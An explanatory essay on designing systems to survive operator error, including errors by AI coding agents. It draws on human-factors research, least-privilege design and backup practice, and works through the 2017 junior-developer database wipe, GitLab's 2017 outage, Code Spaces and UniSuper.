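# Designing systems so that one person's mistake, or one AI agent's, cannot cause catastrophic loss

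## What the principle says and where it comes from

Software companies keep their customers' records in databases that somebody has to be able to change, move and occasionally delete. Anyone who can do that on purpose can also do it by accident, and one command typed into the wrong window can erase years of records in seconds. Many of the engineers who run such systems hold that no single error of this kind should be enough to cause a catastrophic loss, and that when one is, it is the system that needs fixing. The idea is older than their profession and developed in aviation, medicine and heavy industry.

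The principle has two parts. The first is about design. Even skilled people make mistakes at some rate, so whoever builds a system should build it to survive those mistakes. The second is about the review after an error. Reviewers should first ask what made the error possible, and then ask who made it. A company can accept the first part and ignore the second, for example by keeping excellent backups but firing anyone whose mistake makes them necessary.

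An operator here is any person, script or AI agent that issues commands to a live system. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a copy for trying out changes. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands by itself to complete a task. The people who first developed the principle had human operators in mind.

### Blaming the person, or examining the system

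In the early twentieth century, people who studied accidents tended to blame the person closest to them. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, published in 2025, describes Heinrich's well-known domino model from the 1930s. The model has five dominoes that fall in sequence, and four of them (the person's fault, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, the injury) mainly concern the individual. Persuasion was the natural remedy. An essay in the nuclear trade journal NEI Magazine recalls a report from the late 1920s in which one of the first safety officers at the chemical company ICI said that most accidents came from human failing and concluded that the company must persuade people to take more care.

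In the 1940s the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots who had just landed so often retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. According to Stanton, a human-factors researcher, Chapanis found that the designer had put two identical toggle switches side by side. Chapanis called this the designer's error and proposed moving the switches apart and making them easy to distinguish, which would work without pilots having to become more skilled.

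In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining accidents. The person approach attributes them to an individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and managers who take it respond with posters, new procedures, retraining, discipline or the threat of a lawsuit. The system approach treats errors as consequences of earlier conditions in the system, and after an accident "the important issue is not who blundered, but how and why the defences failed".

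Reason grants that the person approach has its attractions. Blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, it suits managers who want to keep the institution out of it, and it is legally convenient, at least in Britain. These reasons explain why the habit persists, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. Reason argues that the best people often make the worst mistakes, so getting rid of bad people leaves much of the danger in place. Mishaps also recur in patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so whoever replaces a dismissed operator faces the same risk. He also cites aviation maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. That figure comes from one industry and depends on who decided what counted as blameless, but if it is even roughly right, punishment can address only a small share of lapses.

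His account of causes distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by somebody in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, procedure writers or senior managers introduced earlier, sometimes through a decision that was reasonable at the time. It can lie dormant for years. Some latent conditions, such as time pressure, understaffing or inexperience, make errors more likely. *Tackling medication errors*, a 2025 paper on safety in the use of medicines, lists "performing a task for the first time" among the common precursors of error. Other latent conditions leave a gap in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Although the form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, people can find latent conditions beforehand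 if they look for them.

Reason's picture of how the two combine became famous as the Swiss cheese model. A hazardous system has several layers of defence, some engineered (alarms, physical barriers, automatic shutdowns), others made of people or procedures. Every layer has holes, which open, close and move. One hole normally does no harm, because another layer stops the error. An accident happens when the holes in many layers line up for a moment and let the hazard through. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the picture draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. This limits the model, because an attacker looks for holes and an operator can create one by knowingly switching off a safeguard.

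The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), an American report on patient safety, concludes that large failures come from combinations of factors so specific that the same combination is unlikely to occur again. A reviewer who deals only with the final unsafe act, by firing or retraining whoever committed it, therefore guards against an event that probably would not have recurred and leaves the latent weaknesses in place. This is consistent with Reason's remark that mishaps recur in patterns if individual latent weaknesses recur but combine differently each time. Hindsight also makes reviews harder, because people who know the outcome find obvious what nobody saw at the time and tend to settle on one cause. Software companies call their version of such a review a blameless post-mortem, which is a written review that seeks an incident's causes without punishing those who took part.

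### Slips, mistakes and violations

The remedies that can work depend on the kind of human failure. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes errors, which are unintended, from violations, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule.

Errors divide further into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when an operator who means to delete a table in staging types the command into the window connected to production. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when the operator deletes a database in the false belief that it is disused. Borrowing a colleague's password because the proper approval takes two days would be a violation. These terms don't describe how serious the harm is. A doctor who writes 10 mg when they mean 1 mg has made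 a slip, and the Institute of Medicine warns against assuming that slips are minor.

According to the HSE, slips commonly occur in highly trained procedures, where the person no longer needs to concentrate, and training cannot eliminate them. The operator already knows what to do, and practice may even make slips more likely by making the action automatic. Training does help against mistakes, where the person lacks knowledge, though by the NEI Magazine essay's reasoning the first step would be to check whether the task could be simpler.

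A threat of punishment works by leading people to weigh a shortcut against the penalty and decide against it, so it does not help with slips, which involve no such decision. The operator has chosen the correct action, believes it is happening, and discovers the mistake only when the data are gone. *Framework for analysing risk and safety in clinical medicine* traces errors mainly to "informational problems" such as forgetting and inattention, and a penalty does not help the operator know which window is active. This is the reason for the essay's rule that blame is relevant only when the person had a choice.

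Fear of punishment surely leads some operators to choose careful habits in advance, such as reading every command twice. But these habits are themselves routines, and slips and lapses occur in routines. People who expect punishment also report fewer near misses, so the organisation finds fewer latent conditions.

Violations involve a choice, which sanctions can influence. Even so, the HSE advises finding out why the rule was broken, because unworkable rules lead to violations and investigators often treat a badly trained person's mistake as a violation. The essay adds that managers may praise a departure from the rules as initiative when it succeeds but call it a violation when it fails. A just culture is a policy of accepting honest error without punishment while keeping sanctions for reckless or malicious conduct. *Why Accountability Sharing in Health Care Organizational Cultures Means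 Patients Are Probably Safer* (Eng and Schweikart, 2020) would limit punishment further, to people who wilfully and irremediably caused harm. It is hard to decide where recklessness begins, and in the case of the American nurse RaDonda Vaught the question went to a criminal court.

To some extent, this approach shifts the blame to managers and designers. According to the essay, every accident is due to human error, by the manager who decided what to do, the designer who decided how, or the operator who did it. But managers and designers usually have time to check their work and catch their mistakes before anything happens. An operator at a live system often doesn't, which is a good reason to put the effort into the design.

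### Two rules from 1975

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion while working on a different problem, which was how to control who could read or change what on a machine that many people shared. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer published an article in 1974 with five design principles drawn from his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system, and the next year he and Michael Schroeder expanded it into a tutorial. The tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight principles that lecturers still teach. Levchenko (2017) reproduced the original pages in *Principles*, his slides for a university course in computer security.

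One of the eight is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Although the paper is about unauthorised use, its main reason for this rule is to limit the damage from an accident or error. In current usage, least privilege means giving each operator only the permissions a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. An operator usually holds these permissions through a credential or token, a secret such as a password or key that a system accepts as proof of permission to act. The credential works for anyone who holds it, whatever their purpose. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the amount of damage that one action, or one stolen or misused credential, can do.

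Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, an idea Saltzer and Schroeder credit to Roger Needham. Different people can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. In software, the principle usually takes the form of two-person approval, where the system won't run an action until a second person approves it. This protects only against single failures, so the action still goes through if both people hold the same false belief or if the approver signs without reading.

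Each of these is an enforced limit, which the system applies whatever the operator intends. A warning in a setup guide is only an instruction, which the operator must read, remember and choose to follow. The difference matters most for slips. An operator who types a delete command into the wrong window intends to obey the warning but breaks it by accident, whereas a credential that cannot delete production data still blocks the command.

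Such limits slow people down, and people under pressure find ways around them. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this, and another of their eight principles is that mechanisms should be easy enough to use that people apply them routinely. They presented all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### Expected loss, and which part of it a defence reduces

A small formula helps to keep the defences apart:

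*expected loss per year = errors per year × average loss per error*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's operators run 500,000 commands a year on production and that one in 100,000 goes badly wrong. That makes five errors a year. If each costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $5 million. Halving the error rate by making operators more careful would reduce the loss to $2.5 million. Leaving the error rate unchanged but limiting the damage from each error to an hour's interruption, at a cost of, say, $10,000, would reduce it to $50,000.

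The case is stronger when one error could destroy the company, because the chance of it happening then matters more than the average. With a probability *p* of error per command and *n* independent commands, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the company above, that is about 99.3% in a year. If greater care halved *p*, the chance would still be about 92%. No realistic amount of care makes such a company safe, which supports Reason's (1995) claim in *Understanding adverse events* that human fallibility can be moderated but never eliminated.

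The formula's inputs may be unreliable. The HSE says a common pitfall in risk assessment is to give precise probabilities of human failure, usually very low ones, without documenting the assumptions or data behind them. The formula is more useful for comparing defences than for calculating how much protection each one provides.

The psychologist James Reason divides error management into reducing dangerous errors and containing the effects of those that still occur. Donald Norman, also a psychologist, looked for designs that minimise both the occurrence of error and its effects in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. *Everyday psychology and design of software*, a posting to an academic mailing list, reproduces his credo, which begins "If an error is possible, someone will make it." Norman concludes that the designer should make errors unlikely, easy to detect, small in their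 consequences and, if possible, reversible. Prevention lowers the error rate, while limits on damage and recovery both lower the loss per error.

| Defence | How it works | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for staging and production | A command meant for staging fails if it reaches production | Error rate |
| Two-person approval | A second person can stop the action before it runs | Error rate |
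| Least privilege | Some harmful commands fail, and the rest reach less data | Error rate and loss per error |
| Cap on how much one command can remove | The damage stops at a set size | Loss per error, by limiting damage |
| Soft delete | The system marks data as deleted and hides it, but keeps it recoverable for a set period | Loss per error, by recovery |
| Snapshot | A copy of a disk or database at one moment, often stored beside the original | Loss per error, by recovery, if the copy survives |
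| Independent backup | A copy that the failure, command or credential that destroys the original cannot also destroy | Loss per error, by recovery |

Two measures describe how good a recovery is. The recovery point is how much recent data is lost after a restore, and the recovery time is how long the restore takes. If a company copies its database at midnight, loses the original at six in the evening and needs five hours to restore it, customers lose eighteen hours of work and get the service back at eleven that night. Recovery brings back deleted data but does nothing about leaked data.

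An independent backup protects against more than a snapshot does because layers of defence add the most protection when they fail independently. If three defences each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single credential can open all three, anyone who misuses it has only one layer to get through, even though a diagram of the system will still show three. A backup that nobody has ever restored may also offer less protection than it appears to. It may have been empty for months, a latent condition in Reason's sense, and the recovery time in the company's plans is a guess until somebody has timed a restore.

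## A new developer wipes a production database on the first day, 2017

In June 2017 an anonymous junior developer wrote on a Reddit careers forum for programmers that they had erased their company's production database on the first day of their first proper job after university. They asked how much trouble they were in. The Register's *First-day-on-the-job dev* quotes the post at length.

The company had given the poster a document on how to set up their computer. One step was to run a small script that created a personal database of test data and displayed its address, username and password. The next was to copy those values into the computer's settings. The poster wrote that "for whatever reason" they instead copied the values in the document, which were for the production database. The company's automated tests add fake data and clear existing data between runs, so running them with those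 values emptied the production database. About 30 minutes passed before anyone understood what had happened.

The chief technology officer told the poster to leave and never come back, and said that lawyers would need to get involved because the loss was so severe. The poster, who had moved across the country for the job, pleaded for a chance to help but did not get one. The post drew more than 4,000 comments, and many commenters thought the poster was probably not legally liable. It is unknown whether the lawyers ever took any action.

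Nobody has publicly identified the company, and the whole account rests on this one post. Quartz's *The tech world is rallying around a young developer* includes the caveat "If the story is real". A recent hoax had given readers reason for caution. As Vanian (2016) reported in *Guy Who Accidentally Deleted His Company Is Just A Prankster*, a man had claimed on a help forum to have erased his web-hosting company, backups included, with one line of code. Major news outlets covered the story before he admitted making it up to promote a start-up. When somebody mentioned that hoax in a MetaFilter discussion, chaoticgood's *A Junior Software Developer has a really bad first day* (2017), several people replied that the new story was different because it was so ordinary.

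They had a point, because much the same thing had happened in November 2010 to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *Today’s Outage* explains that a configuration error made the automated tests run against the production database, and that the tests began, as they always did, by destroying the database and creating it again. The Reddit post is weak evidence about one company, but GitHub's outage shows that the danger it describes is real.

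### Which defence would have prevented the loss

The production credentials were in a document that every newcomer used. If the document had contained made-up values, the same slip would have produced a connection error, and the poster would have looked for the real credentials. This change alone would have prevented the loss, and it would have taken a few minutes. The same kind of accident could still have happened another way, because developers also copy production credentials onto their own machines to investigate problems using real data. In *I deleted the production database by accident* (2020), a founder attributes his own accident to having production settings accessible on his development machine.

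The credentials also let anyone who used them delete data. A developer on their first day needs no access to production, so least privilege would have prevented the loss too. Even a read-only credential would have kept the data intact, although it would still have exposed customers' records to anyone with the setup guide. One commenter on the case complained that the account had permission to drop tables, which means deleting them along with their contents. Removing only that permission might not have prevented the loss, because tests can also empty a table without dropping it, and many applications need permission to delete rows for their everyday work.

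The new developer's computer could connect to the production database. Blocking connections from developers' machines would have prevented the loss by itself, even with a correct password. It would also protect against a developer who copies credentials for some other reason. GitHub chose this remedy after its own accident and planned to make production unreachable from the machine that ran the tests.

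The separation between test and production has to be enforced, because a default setting can change. In March 2019, staff at the University of Cambridge restored the previous night's backup over the live system while rehearsing a recovery of the university's code-hosting service, which destroyed that day's data. A programming error had changed the default target from "test" to "production", according to the university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report*. In its first notice to users, *Data loss incident* (2019), the university accepted that its processes should have made this impossible.

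The tests could have checked which database they were about to clear. Rails, a popular framework for building web applications, already had a check of this kind. It stores the name of the environment inside the database, and certain destructive commands stop if that name is "production". Richard Schneeman, who came up with the idea, defended it in *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, an online discussion among Rails developers, saying he wanted a system in which "you're safe(r) even when you're not being careful". But the Ruby Toolbox's *rails_db_guard* describes an add-on written because the check doesn't stop destructive actions that start inside the application, for example from its console.

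Database Cleaner, a tool that clears databases between tests, added two safeguards in March 2018, nine months after the Reddit post, according to its change log. One stops the tool if the computer's settings are labelled as production. It would probably have missed this accident, since a new developer's computer would normally be labelled as development. The other stops the tool if the database address points to a remote machine, which would probably have prevented the accident. The post does not name the tools the company used, so it is unclear whether either safeguard was available to it.

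Working backups would have made the deletion much less serious, though they would not have prevented it. The founder in 2020 had his service back online 30 minutes after his mistake and lost seven hours of scoreboard data. GitHub also recovered, though one very large table slowed the restore so much that staff left that table until later.

The evidence that the 2017 company had no usable backup is thin. Quartz wrote that the company did not back up its database, but a commenter in chaoticgood's thread quotes the poster as saying that "from what i can tell the backups were not restoring". The poster got this from watching the company's internal chat, and somebody who had worked there for less than a day may not have been able to tell a failed restore from a slow one. Earlier that year, GitLab, a code-hosting company, had also needed backups that were not there.

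Removing the credentials, restricting them or blocking the connection would each have prevented the loss. A company that leaves production passwords in a setup guide is probably careless about access in general, which makes it less surprising that all of these protections were missing at once. One MetaFilter commenter guessed that somebody wrote the guide when the company had two developers and that nobody had reviewed it since. If that is right, a single latent condition, the lack of review, explains most of the missing protections.

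### The chance of one slip among 40 developers

The poster put the size of the development team at around 40. Suppose that each developer who works through the guide has a 1% chance of copying the wrong values. The 1% is invented, but it is low enough that most managers would never see the slip in any one person. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 40 makes it is

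*1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%*

After 69 newcomers the probability passes 50%.

The guide could have been dangerous even if, as the CTO might reply, dozens of people had used it without trouble. Nobody outside the company knows how many had, but suppose it was 39. If each had a 1% chance of wiping the database, the chance that none of them would was about 68%. At 7% each, it was still about 6%.

Firing the person who made the slip leaves the next newcomer's risk at 1%, because they get the same guide with the same credentials in it. It may even raise the company's total risk slightly, because each developer normally sets up a computer only once, when they join, and the company now has to hire a replacement who must do it too.

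This calculation treats all developers as equally careful, and the case for dismissal is better if they aren't. Suppose one newcomer in ten is careless and has a 5% chance of the slip, while everybody else has a 0.5% chance. Slightly more than half of all slips then come from careless people, so a slip gives the employer some information about the person who made it. But even if the company could avoid hiring careless people, its chance of losing the database to one of 40 newcomers would fall only from about 32% to 18%, which is still far too high. Removing the credentials from the guide would reduce the chance of this particular accident to zero, whoever the company hired.

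### Was the company at fault?

The argument against the company is that the danger was foreseeable and easy to remove, and that the poster could not have known about it. Programmers had been writing about accidents of this kind for years. In *Make it harder to ruin your database*, written in the year of GitHub's outage, Palazhchenko (2010) asked the developers of Redmine, a project-management program, to stop its tests from running outside the test environment, and remarked that it was a good thing he had backups. The poster wrote that they had no idea why production credentials were in a setup guide. As with the two identical switches that Chapanis found in the cockpit, the poster had two sets of working credentials to choose from, and only one was safe.

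Most programmers who commented agreed. In a poll by The Register, fewer than 1% of 5,400 respondents thought the company should fire the new developer. *The Junior Dev Who Deleted the Production Database* reports that 45% would have fired the CTO, 10% whoever maintained the backups, and 43% nobody. The respondents were readers of a technology site who chose to vote, so the poll reflects the sympathies of people who can imagine making the same mistake.

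The strongest objection is that the developer did not follow the instructions. Evil HR Lady's *The Worst First Day of Work, Ever* (2017), a post on a human-resources blog, said that the developer destroyed the database "while following the setup instructions". A reader commented that the developer had admitted to not following them. The reader was right. The instructions said to copy the values from the script, and doing so would have harmed nothing. Another reader added that this "bodes ill for a developer who can't follow written instructions".

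This shows that the poster's error was a necessary part of the accident. But the poster would be mainly at fault only if the company could reasonably rely on a written instruction as the sole protection for its data, and experience suggests that it couldn't. A MetaFilter commenter had seen a seasoned software architect and at least four senior engineers copy example values from a document that said, in large bold letters, not to use them. The programmer Zachary Kuhn recalls a senior database administrator who deleted production on his first day. These are only anecdotes, but they make it hard to treat the poster's mistake as a sign of incompetence.

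Another commenter in the same discussion quotes a Wired article about Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the software for the Apollo missions. Hamilton wanted to add code that would stop astronauts from starting a prelaunch program during flight. NASA overruled her, saying astronauts would not make mistakes, so she wrote a note in the documentation telling them not to select the program. In December 1968, five days into the Apollo 8 flight, Jim Lovell selected it by accident, and the program wiped out his navigation data. Hamilton and her colleagues needed nine hours to work out how to restore the data. The written warning did not prevent the mistake, even though Lovell was among the most highly trained operators in the world.

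The reader who corrected the blog also argued that the system should have made such a mistake impossible and that the company should have had backups. The objection therefore supports the view that both sides were at fault, but the company more than the developer.

### Cause, responsibility and punishment

People who agree on the facts of this case can still disagree about how to judge the poster, because causing a loss, being responsible for it and deserving punishment are different things.

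The poster caused the loss in the sense that it would not have happened without them, but so did whoever put the credentials in the guide and whoever let those credentials work from a newcomer's computer. The poster was the easiest to find because they acted last.

Responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have known and changed, and it may include a duty to explain what happened or help put it right. The poster had some responsibility, to read the guide with ordinary care and to be honest afterwards. The managers had much more, since they decided who could reach production. People can also accept responsibility without being punished. One MetaFilter commenter, while a student intern, had wiped out a week of simulations by running a test script with production settings. Colleagues were understanding, and the intern brought them coffee for a week and wrote safeguards to prevent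 a repeat. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *The First Time I Had to Restore a Database* (2020) begins with a similar lapse in the 1990s, by an employee whose job also included changing the backup tapes. The Reddit poster also offered to help, but the CTO refused, even though the poster could have explained exactly which step went wrong.

Punishment needs a further justification, either that the person chose to do something wrong or that the penalty will prevent future harm. Nothing in the post suggests the poster knew the values belonged to production, so there was no wrongful choice to punish. Dismissal would not deter the next slip either, and it might make the consequences worse. Another commenter in the MetaFilter discussion argued that employees who see a colleague fired for a mistake will hide their own and try risky repairs in secret. At this company, the problem took half an hour to discover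 even though nobody was hiding anything.

An employer can also dismiss someone because it doubts that they can do the job, rather than to punish them. One mistake on the first day is weak evidence of inability, and the CTO's threat of legal action suggests that he wanted to punish the developer.

The same reasoning applies to the people whom the commenters wanted to fire instead. Firing the author of the guide would not remove the passwords from it, and including them may have been harmless if the author wrote the guide years earlier for a colleague at the next desk. The CTO is harder to defend, because he had the authority to order a review and, unlike the poster, time to think. Whether he deserved to lose his job depends on whether he knew that the guide contained live credentials, or that nobody had tested the backups, and did nothing. The only account comes from the poster, who was there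 for one day and could not have known what the CTO knew.

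## GitLab, 2017: the backups that were not there

About four months before the Reddit post, an engineer at GitLab deleted the company's production database. GitLab runs GitLab.com, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The Reddit story comes from one anonymous account, but GitLab streamed its repair work on YouTube and published its working notes within a day. The fullest account is GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), in which the chief executive apologised and listed what had gone wrong.

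### The night of 31 January

GitLab kept its data in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, on two servers. The primary did all the work, and the secondary held a continuously updated copy so that it could take over if the primary failed. The primary recorded every change in a log, and the secondary read the log and made the same changes, a process called replication. The servers were named db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com.

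At about 17:20 UTC the engineer copied the production database into staging to test a way of spreading the load over several servers. A scheduled job did this every night, but he wanted fresher data.

From about 19:00 the load on the database rose sharply. GitLab suspected spammers. It later found that part of the load came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff had accidentally scheduled the account for removal. By about 23:00 the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had already discarded parts of the log that the secondary still needed. To rebuild the secondary, somebody had to empty its data directory (the folder that holds the whole database) and run a tool that copies everything over from the primary.

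The engineer correctly emptied the directory on the secondary, but the copying tool would not start. It eventually reported that the primary allowed too few connections for replication. He raised that limit, but PostgreSQL failed to restart because of a different setting, which had been far too high for almost a year without causing trouble. He lowered it and PostgreSQL restarted, but the copying tool waited without printing anything.

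The tool was behaving normally, since it waits silently until the primary begins to send data. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), Simon Riggs, one of PostgreSQL's developers, put the usual wait at about four minutes. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's official documentation made this behaviour clear, and the colleague who knew about it was absent that night. According to the notes GitLab (2017) published the next day, the engineer had meant to stop work at about 23:00 his time but stayed on when replication broke.

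Shortly before 23:30 UTC he guessed that the tool's earlier attempts had left files on the secondary and decided to clear the directory again, but he ran the command on the primary by mistake. By the time he noticed and stopped it, a second or two later, only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

In the terms introduced earlier, this was a slip on top of a mistake. The plan was based on a false belief about the copying tool, but it would have done no harm on the secondary because the secondary was already empty. The slip turned it into a disaster because the next command was run on the primary, which held GitLab's only up-to-date copy of its database after the secondary had been emptied.

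GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost about six hours of changes. The company estimated that the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

### Four procedures and a lucky copy

GitLab had four procedures that might have restored the data. The standard one was a daily job that exported the database to a file with pg_dump and uploaded the file to S3, Amazon's storage service. The engineers found nothing there. The database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the job used pg_dump 9.2, which stops with an error if the database is a newer version. GitLab's software was supposed to choose the right version by checking the data directory, but the job ran on a server that had no data directory, so the software defaulted to 9.2.

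The job sent an email whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the authentication it required. GitLab therefore received no alerts, just as it would have if the backups had been working.

The next possibility was a snapshot of the disks. GitLab rented its servers from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which can take a daily snapshot of an entire disk. Staff had switched this on for the servers that held customers' code, but not for the database servers, because they assumed the other procedures were enough. Even with snapshots, restoring the database could have been slow, since one such restore had taken GitLab more than a week.

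Replication could not help because it had broken down that evening and the engineer had emptied the secondary. A healthy secondary would have kept its data in this accident, since deleting files on one server does not delete them on the other. But a delete command run inside the database would have removed the data from both. *Data Integrity*, a chapter from Google's book on running large systems, warns that replication sends a mistaken deletion to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

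That left the nightly copy for staging, which came from a snapshot of the production disk. This procedure worked, but nobody had designed it for recovery, and the latest scheduled snapshot was almost 24 hours old. By chance, the engineer who deleted the database had taken another snapshot at 17:20, which was only six hours old. GitLab restored most of the data from it.

Recovery was slow. GitLab ran staging on cheap disks that could deliver only about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, copying 300 GB takes more than 11 hours, and it ended up taking about 18. The staging process also removed webhooks, the automatic messages a project sends to other services, so the engineers had to recover those from a separate copy.

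GitLab's post-mortem lists four backup techniques, one of which supplied the copy that GitLab restored. People often say that five out of five backups failed. The phrase comes from the notes GitLab wrote during the emergency, where it counted five techniques and concluded that "none are working reliably or set up in the first place". GitLab seems to have counted the failed exports and the empty S3 storage separately, although these were one procedure.

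The popular version also presents five connected failures as separate pieces of bad luck. GitLab left the disk snapshots off because it trusted its other backups, but nobody was checking them.

GitLab looked for deeper causes with the 5 Whys, a method in which reviewers ask why something happened, then why that happened, and so on. One chain starts from the deletion and ends with the troll who reported an employee. The other starts from the slow restore and ends with the fact that nobody owned the backup procedure, so nobody was responsible for testing it. The second answer is much more useful, because a troll's complaint will probably never again contribute to the deletion of a database, whereas a backup procedure that nobody owned would have made a disk failure, a software bug or an attack just as damaging.

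### How much to lose and how long to wait

*Protecting Data from Ransomware and Other Data Loss Events*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, advises setting targets at the planning stage for recovery point (how much recent data can be lost) and recovery time (how long restoration can take). On the night of the incident, GitLab's recovery point was six hours because an engineer had happened to want fresh test data, and its recovery time was 18 hours because the staging system had cheap, slow disks.

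The recovery point depends mainly on how often a company copies its data. If it copies its database every *T* hours and the database fails at a random moment, it loses *T*/2 hours of data on average and *T* at worst, plus the time the copy takes to complete. With daily copies, the average loss is 12 hours. After the outage, GitLab began taking disk snapshots every hour, which reduced the average loss to 30 minutes.

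But hourly snapshots of this kind sit on the same machine as the database, so anything that destroys the machine destroys them too. Copies kept farther from the original tend to be older and to take longer to make and restore. In an example from Google, a change reaches a replica within seconds, an export of the database takes 40 minutes, and a full copy of the underlying files takes hours. Restoring usually takes about as long as copying. Google advises keeping several kinds, such as a few days of frequent local snapshots and less frequent full copies kept for longer.

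Point-in-time recovery nearly solves the problem of losing recent data. The company keeps a full copy of the database and continuously sends the log of changes to separate storage. To recover, an engineer restores the full copy and replays the log up to just before the mistake. Only the latest changes, which had not yet been sent from the server, are lost. GitLab now treats any change as at risk until it has reached a secondary database or the separate storage.

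In January 2017 GitLab had no such archive. With one, the secondary could have fetched the missing parts of the log and caught up automatically, and nobody would have been emptying data directories by hand late at night. Because there was no archive, GitLab also had no log to replay after the deletion.

Being able to restore data from a chosen moment is even more valuable when the loss is gradual. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that software bugs caused the most common losses visible to users, and that the hardest losses to repair were those discovered weeks or months after the bug was released. In early 2012, a faulty deletion program at Google Music removed about 600,000 audio tracks belonging to 21,000 users. An engineer discovered the loss a month later while investigating a user's complaint about skipped songs. Google recovered 436,223 tracks from more than 5,000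 backup tapes, which were delivered by truck. The other 161,000 or so had been deleted before they were backed up. Most of these were purchased or promotional tracks that Google could replace with its store's copies, but it had to instruct users' devices to upload the rest again.

So a company needs to keep old copies for longer than it takes to notice a problem. But it can't keep them forever, because people who delete their data are entitled to expect that it will be erased. The same conflict limits soft delete, which comes up again in Atlassian's 2022 accident.

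### Copies that fail together

The best-known backup rule, 3-2-1, is to keep three copies of anything important, on two types of storage, with one copy somewhere else. Ruggiero and Heckathorn's *Data Backup Options* traces it to a 2009 handbook for photographers by Peter Krogh. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, still recommends it to businesses in *Back Up Business Data*. The rule works well against a broken disk or an office fire.

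On paper, GitLab did reasonably well by the 3-2-1 rule, with a live database, a recent copy in staging and an export at Amazon. But the rule by itself only counts copies, so a company can satisfy it with files that nobody can restore or copies that one person can delete. CISA and NIST both also advise testing backups and keeping some copies offline.

The second problem destroyed Code Spaces, another code-hosting company. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's closing notice. On 17 June 2014 an attacker flooded its servers with traffic and demanded a large fee to stop. The attacker had also got into the control panel for the company's Amazon account. When staff changed the passwords, the attacker used logins prepared in advance and began deleting things. Within about 12 hours most of the company's data, machine configurations and backups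 were partly or completely gone, including what it called its offsite backups. Some customers could still export their code, but Code Spaces could not afford the refunds and repairs, and it closed.

The notice does not explain how the intruder got in. The company's "offsite" backups were stored in a separate location, but anyone who got into the control panel could delete them along with the original, so they were not independent.

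In 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper, which has more than 600,000 members, lost its systems through no action of its own. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff had set up part of UniSuper's computing a year earlier with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the tool set a term of one year. When the term ended, the system deleted everything in that part without warning UniSuper, because it sent warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested. UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations to protect against outages, but the deletion removed both (UniSuper, 2024). Members could not use their online accounts from 29 April to 15 May.

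According to Google's later review, backups in its own storage service, in the same region, survived and were instrumental in UniSuper's recovery, together with third-party backup software. In a joint statement with Google at the time, UniSuper had credited backups at another provider with reducing the loss and speeding up the recovery, and many people wrongly concluded that these alone had saved the fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) states that UniSuper would have lost everything without them.

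According to the review, both deleted copies and the surviving backups were in the same region, so distance did not affect what was lost. The backups survived because they belonged to a separate service that the deletion did not touch. Storing copies far apart protects them from floods and fires, but not from a deletion that can reach everything the same account, subscription or credential controls.

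A copy at another provider still protects against more, because a customer whose account is blocked cannot reach the backups inside it, even if they are intact. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that on 20 May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the account of the hosting company Railway, taking the company offline.

The cost of a shared cause is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a company has four copies of its data and that each is unusable 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are unusable at once is

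*0.1^4 = 0.0001, or 0.01%*

Now suppose that there is also a 2% chance of something that ruins all four together, such as a stolen administrator's password. The chance of having no usable copy becomes

*0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2%*

This is 200 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared cause is much more likely than four separate failures. In that case, adding more copies of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while moving one copy out of reach of the shared cause reduces it a great deal.

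| Arrangement | Chance that no copy is usable |
|---|---|
| Four independent copies | 0.01% |
| Four copies with a 2% shared cause | 2.01% |
| Ten copies with the same shared cause | 2.00% |
| Four copies, one of them out of reach of the shared cause | 0.21% |
| The same four, if testing cuts the isolated copy's own failure rate to 1% | 0.02% |

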